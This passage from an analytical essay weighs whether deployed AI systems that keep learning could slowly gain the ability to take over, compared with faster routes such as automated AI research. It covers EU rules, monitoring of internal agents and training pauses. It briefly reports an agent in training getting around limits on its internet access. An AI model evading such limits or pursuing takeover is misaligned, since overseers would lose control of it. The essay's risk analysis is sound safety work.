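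Small updates can also add up unnoticed. CERRE generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification, but it suggests that the EU's AI Office could periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. This would be the legal equivalent of comparing each test with the release score. CERRE adds that regulators should weigh the benefit against the extra work for companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or gave input to the paper's series.

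The EU AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A system whose weights change gradually without anyone redesigning it might never meet that condition.

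The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed these dates, amended Article 43 but not its rule on learning systems. It requires the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 September 2027 on plans for monitoring products after release. It also lets the AI Office inspect premises and order access to certain systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials could use these powers to examine a learning system long after its first assessment.

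The freight assistant would probably not count as high-risk unless the company used it for something like screening job applicants. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no first assessment to compare later versions with. An agent could also end up doing high-risk work as part of a larger task, without anyone having decided to use it that way. The Act's rule on learning is therefore least suited to general-purpose agents, the systems in which slow growth would matter most.

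### Who is responsible for what a system has learned

Some laws, including the AI Act and California's SB 53, use the amount of computing that went into training a model to determine whether it is regulated. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that this measure becomes a less reliable guide to capability if models keep gaining abilities while in use. A model below the limit at release could become more capable than one above it.

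Learning also makes it harder to decide who should pay for harm. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that effectively stops its model from discriminating by race. Another company adapts the model for the insurance industry, and after long use by an insurance agent, it starts to discriminate again. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it, and probably couldn't have detected it. The developer knows far more about models but didn't control what this one learned.

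Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, perhaps of individual users' copies, which could seriously invade their privacy. Regulators could instead control how developers allow their models to change. Supervision is hardest when each copy learns separately on a customer's own computers. Systems whose developer merges the copies' weights are the most likely to become dangerous through slow growth, but they may also be the easiest to supervise because the developer clearly controls the result.

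Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, thinks governments shouldn't lock in safety rules for AI now. Most proposals assume that a developer trains a model, checks it and then releases it, but he expects this to end once models update every day. Rules based on that sequence could entrench an outdated and possibly counterproductive approach. He therefore prefers monthly or quarterly inspections, if governments are to evaluate AI companies at all.

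The AI Act gives him some support. It entered into force in 2024, its main requirements for high-risk systems start more than three years later, and its rule on learning depends on an initial assessment that most general-purpose systems never undergo. But waiting is also risky, because by the time anyone knows exactly how these systems learn, many businesses may depend on them, and the systems' developers will have much more to lose from a cap or a reset. The commercial pressures that Patel himself describes would make voluntary inspections hard to keep up.

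Governments would probably need a law to make his inspections compulsory. It could require developers to keep a working copy of every version they release, and inspectors to compare the current system with both the copy kept at release and the system they saw last quarter. The law wouldn't have to specify how a system learns.

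## How slow growth compares with faster routes

Even if nobody stops a slow learner, another AI may reach the same capability first. Suppose the freight assistant would need fifteen years of practice before it could take over, but in year six a laboratory trains a model that already can. The assistant's progress would then no longer matter much. So someone could accept every premise of the argument for slow growth and still think slow growth is unimportant.

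Laboratories could build an AI that is transformative or able to take over by training better models, as they do now. AI systems could also automate the research that produces those models, so that each generation speeds up the next. Or somebody could invent a kind of AI that learns far better than language models do.

### New models from the laboratories

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). To keep up with the best models through practice alone, the freight assistant would have to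 gain one point every 26 days.

New models soon overtake the leading one. On a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on 7 September 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 had passed both by 29 September. A model that learns slowly after release therefore competes with a series of newer models, which people can also use to defend against it.

### AI that does AI research

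In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that improves the next AI systems, which then do more of that research. One sign of progress towards this is how well models do on a benchmark where they must rerun a published study's code and reproduce its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

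Anthropic also rates how much of its own research AI does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It did not reach AL5 in any area.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for measuring AI's share of research work, and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The share of work is also a poor guide to speed. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this problem at Anthropic,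 where human code review has become the slowest step because Claude writes so much of the code.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share.

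The estimate could be too high, because it relies on tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't verify it properly, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by arguing that the details would help others go faster, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that development could accelerate further by default.

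A company can speed up for a while because it keeps adding computers and staff. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if those inputs stayed fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It corresponds to a *p* above 1 in the growth equation used earlier for slow learning. They reduce the question to three numbers:

*r* × *u* × *k* > 1.

Here *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. The number *k* is how many points the Epoch index rises when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, and is estimated at 6.5. The last term, *u*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. The product of *r*, *k* and *u* exceeds 1 only if *u* is more than about 0.15, which means each point must make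 research at least about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate *u* from a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported getting four times as much done with Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that each point is worth more than it used to be.

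The gain would have to be more than ninefold to reach 15% a point over the same 16 points. Diario Popular reports that in informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees put the gain as high as twelvefold. But they were using a later model, which probably scores higher and so would need a larger gain to reach 15% a point. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. A METR note (2026) by two of the paper's co-authors calls the calculation a very loose first draft and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

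Even if the loop sustained itself, it might not last long. AI may be good at improving some parts of training and bad at others. If a program already runs at 50% of a chip's possible speed, no amount of research can more than double its speed on that chip. Experiments also need computing power. They took up about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and a million AI researchers would still have to wait their turn to run them.

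### A sudden jump from a new kind of AI

Byrnes doubts that language models can invent new fields, and expects the danger to come from a fairly simple way of learning that nobody has found yet. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that this method will lead to AI far beyond human ability soon after it begins to work. His main evidence is the human brain, whose cortex he describes as a more or less uniform learning system that starts from random connections. People with the same basic brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, although that design evolved for none of them.

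Byrnes thinks that once such an AI does anything impressive, developers will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to make it superintelligent, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions for the same step. Byrnes expects that step to take at most two years, and possibly only a single training run. He also guesses that training could run on roughly one gaming graphics chip, so tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it. He thinks such AI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

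Byrnes argues that such a method could still be undiscovered despite the billions of dollars companies have spent on AI, because simple ideas can take a long time to find, as wheels on suitcases did. One objection is that developers would at first make up for weak learning by making the AI faster or larger, or by running more copies, which would spread progress over many years. He answers that something would have to keep holding the AI back after it had become impressive, and he can't see what that would be.

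The brain is good evidence that a much better way of learning exists, but weaker evidence that the last steps to finding it will be quick and easy. Byrnes presents most of his numbers as guesses. The brain's design evolved over a very long time, and people may need a lot of work to rediscover the details. Still, nobody can measure progress towards an undiscovered method, so a lack of visible progress is weak evidence of how far away it is.

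This AI would learn continually but quickly, and Byrnes expects it to become superintelligent before anyone releases it. He argues that even if moderately capable AIs had been spreading around the world for five years, a far more capable AI that arrived later would still find plenty of ways to gain power. A slow learner that took control first might therefore lose it, unless it could stop people from building a more capable one.

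### How often the slow route would come first

Slow growth takes many years, so it may seem that a faster route will nearly always get there first. But that depends on how likely the faster routes are to get there at all. Suppose slow learning has a constant rate *s* per year of producing an AI that crosses the threshold, and the faster routes together have a rate *f*. If the routes are independent, the chance that slow learning crosses first within *T* years is

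(*s* / (*s* + *f*)) × (1 − e^(−(*s* + *f*)*T*)).

The first part is the slow route's share of all first crossings, and the second is the chance that any route crosses in time. The table uses a slow rate of 1% a year and a period of 20 years.

| Yearly rate of the faster routes | Slow route first | A faster route first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 0% | 82% |
| 1% | 16% | 16% | 67% |
| 5% | 12% | 58% | 30% |
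| 35% | 3% | 97% | Under 1% |

Nobody knows the real rates. The 35% is roughly what is implied by a May 2026 forecast from Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, who gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI might still be unable to take over, so the last row may overstate the rate for the faster routes.

If faster routes succeed at a rate of 5% a year, competition from them lowers the slow route's chance only from 18% to 12%, and there is a 37% chance that none of them succeeds within 20 years. Somebody who agrees with Clark can mostly ignore slow growth, but it matters to anyone who thinks the faster routes could easily stall.

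Assuming a constant rate overstates the chance that slow growth crosses the threshold first, because an AI that improves gradually is least likely to cross it in the early years. Suppose slow learning can't succeed for the first ten years, then succeeds at a rate of 2% a year for the next ten. Its chance of success without competition is still 18%, but this falls to about 9% if faster routes succeed at a rate of 5% a year throughout.

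### How the routes affect one another

The calculation also wrongly treats the routes as independent. A better base model should get more out of each experience, because it can write more useful notes and judge its own work more accurately. Progress in the laboratories therefore helps slow learners as well as their competitors.

Learning on the job could speed up AI research. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If agents like these slowly built up and kept knowledge of the company's code and experiments, that knowledge would help build the next model, whereas a freight assistant's experience mostly makes it better at freight.

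Customers can contribute to the same loop through the money and data that come from their use of AI, which Cunningham and colleagues include in one version of their model. More capable systems bring in more revenue, which pays for computing, and the extra economic activity produces training data. They expect loops through the wider economy to work more slowly than the research loop, but a single company can already buy more chips as its revenue grows.

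They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than in messier work. Deployed systems could then provide some of the missing experience of messy work. Alternatively, an AI used only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates its own weights during deployment. Developers could install this algorithm in systems that had been learning slowly for years, and those systems would then learn fast.

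These connections change the slow route's odds. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard to improve. The slow and fast rates are 1.8% and 9% a year if it is easy, and 0.2% and 1% if it is hard. The averages are still 1% and 5%, but the slow route's chance of coming first within 20 years falls from 12% to about 9%, because slow learning is likely to succeed only when faster routes are too.

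The two rates could also move in opposite directions if limits on laboratory training, such as a shortage of computing power, slowed AI research while deployed systems kept gaining experience. If the slow rate is 1.8% when the fast rate is 1%, and 0.2% when the fast rate is 9%, the slow route's chance rises to about 15%. The rates seem more likely to rise and fall together, however, since both routes depend on the same base models.

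### When strong learning on the job might arrive

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel forecasts that human-level continual learning will take 5 to 10 years. He supports this by comparing continual learning with learning inside the context window, which GPT-3 showed to be powerful and which developers are still improving. He expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 from models that still can't do all office work.

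One reply to the essay argues that AI research could shorten this wait. If a later version of Claude can do nearly all the coding and is fairly good at interpreting experiments, research that would otherwise take another 5 to 15 years might take 1 to 3. Patel had considered a similar idea and found it very implausible. People have searched for most of a century without finding the algorithm for general intelligence, so he doubts that an AI without a child's ability to learn will find it. He adds that companies wouldn't pay to train models to make PowerPoint slides if they expected the models to soon learn such things on their own.

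Patel is right that buying so much special training is odd for a company that expects the problem to disappear. But the reply depends only on AI making human researchers faster, and METR's study suggests that it does. If the whole field worked 1.9 times as fast as Patel assumed, his estimate of 5 to 10 years would fall to roughly 3 to 5. This shorter estimate may be too optimistic, because METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to check, and learning on the job is hard to check.

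Subramani and Arike asked a few AI safety researchers related questions while preparing their 2026 posts on continual learning. Five of seven gave less than a 50% chance that continual learners would be in wide use within three years. Four of six gave more than a 50% chance that the first transformative AIs would be continual learners, and three of those put it above 70%. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

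So few answers are weak evidence of what researchers in general think, and Subramani and Arike call the survey fairly low-effort. The question about transformative AI also doesn't cover how the AI became transformative. A model that could do most jobs on its first day and also learned from its users would count as a continual learner, even though slow growth had contributed nothing to making it transformative. The answers are therefore consistent with a future in which a faster route produces transformative AI first and that AI also happens to keep learning.

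### If training stops while deployed systems keep learning

A long pause in training would slow the laboratories and leave AIs that learn slowly after release with less competition. AI companies did pause some work in 2026, though much more briefly. OpenAI paused work in August (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*) and delayed its largest planned run (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India reported a broader pause at OpenAI in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access.

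| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, by 31 August | Riskier reinforcement-learning tasks, along with outside tests of hacking skills | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it is confident that it has more safeguards |

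The pauses with a known end were too short to matter for slow growth. A skill that grew by 3% a month would rise by about 1.4% in two weeks. The scope of the pauses is more informative. The August measures stopped training and tests, so an assistant already at work could have kept taking notes. The September announcement also mentioned tool use. If that restriction applied to customers' copies, it would stop most agents from working and therefore from learning, but press reports treated the announcement mainly as a pause in training.

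If a pause lasted for years, slow learners wouldn't get better base models, so they wouldn't become faster learners that way. But developers would also stop replacing them. In the earlier example with 5% forgetting a month, this would raise the assistant's ceiling from 8.4 units of learning to 20. Its developer could also use researchers and computers freed by the pause to improve the assistant's notes or run more copies.

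IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests that if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, policy should encourage companies to move computing and talent out of it, for example into running existing models and developing new applications. That would slow the research loop, but there would be more copies of deployed systems, and they would gain more experience. Anyone designing a pause would therefore need to specify whether small weight updates count as training and what systems may keep in their notes.

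Pausing could still reduce the danger. In the calculation above, a slow rate of 1% a year and a fast rate of 5% a year give a 70% chance that any AI crosses the threshold within 20 years. If a pause cut the fast rate to 1% but doubled the slow rate to 2%, that chance would fall to 45%, and slow growth would account for two-thirds of it. The pause would stop helping only if the slow rate rose fivefold, to 5%.

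The pause would also have to cover more than one company. The Next Web reports that Anthropic argues one laboratory stopping alone would only change which one leads, and that Anthropic wants a pause that several laboratories in several countries could verify. Inspectors would probably find it easier to confirm that a huge training run had stopped than that thousands of customers' copies had stopped updating.

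### Likelihood, warning and preparation

On present evidence, slow growth is less likely to come first than either better laboratory models or AI that speeds up AI research. Both are already making measurable progress, while no experiment has shown general ability growing for years through ordinary use. Slow growth is much harder to compare with Byrnes's sudden jump, because neither has a track record.

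| Route | Evidence that it is under way | Likely warning | What would help with slow growth too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better laboratory models | Strong | Tests before each release | Tests for dangerous skills and better computer security |
| AI that does AI research | Strong for faster research, weak for a loop that sustains itself | Uncertain, since companies hold most of the evidence | Monitoring of agents inside AI companies |
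| A new kind of AI | Almost none | Two years at most, with few visible signs | Research on keeping an AI's goals stable as it learns |
| Slow growth after release | Weak | Years, if testers compare each version with the release | Not applicable |

Slow growth could give the most warning, but only to people who look for it. People who look for rapid progress from automated research may still miss it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. METR's estimate is an example of this dependence, because Anthropic invited the study and decided what the public could see.

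Monitoring agents as they work would help with both automated research and slow growth. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's internal research agents before it happens. Another system reviews records afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. It flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. A company could use much the same system to monitor a fleet of freight assistants, though people who check so few records might miss gradual changes in the assistants' behaviour.

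Other preparations help with only some routes. Tracking large data centres could reveal a big training run, but a system that learns through notes doesn't need one, and Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI he describes won't either. He wants researchers to work out how to align and safely test that AI while it still looks unimportant. Some of this work would also apply to slow learners, because he expects the AI to fail to understand something during a test and then work it out later. Testers used to tracking a changing system would be better prepared for this. But the AI Byrnes describes might change more in a week than a slow learner does in years, so monthly or quarterly inspections could come too late.
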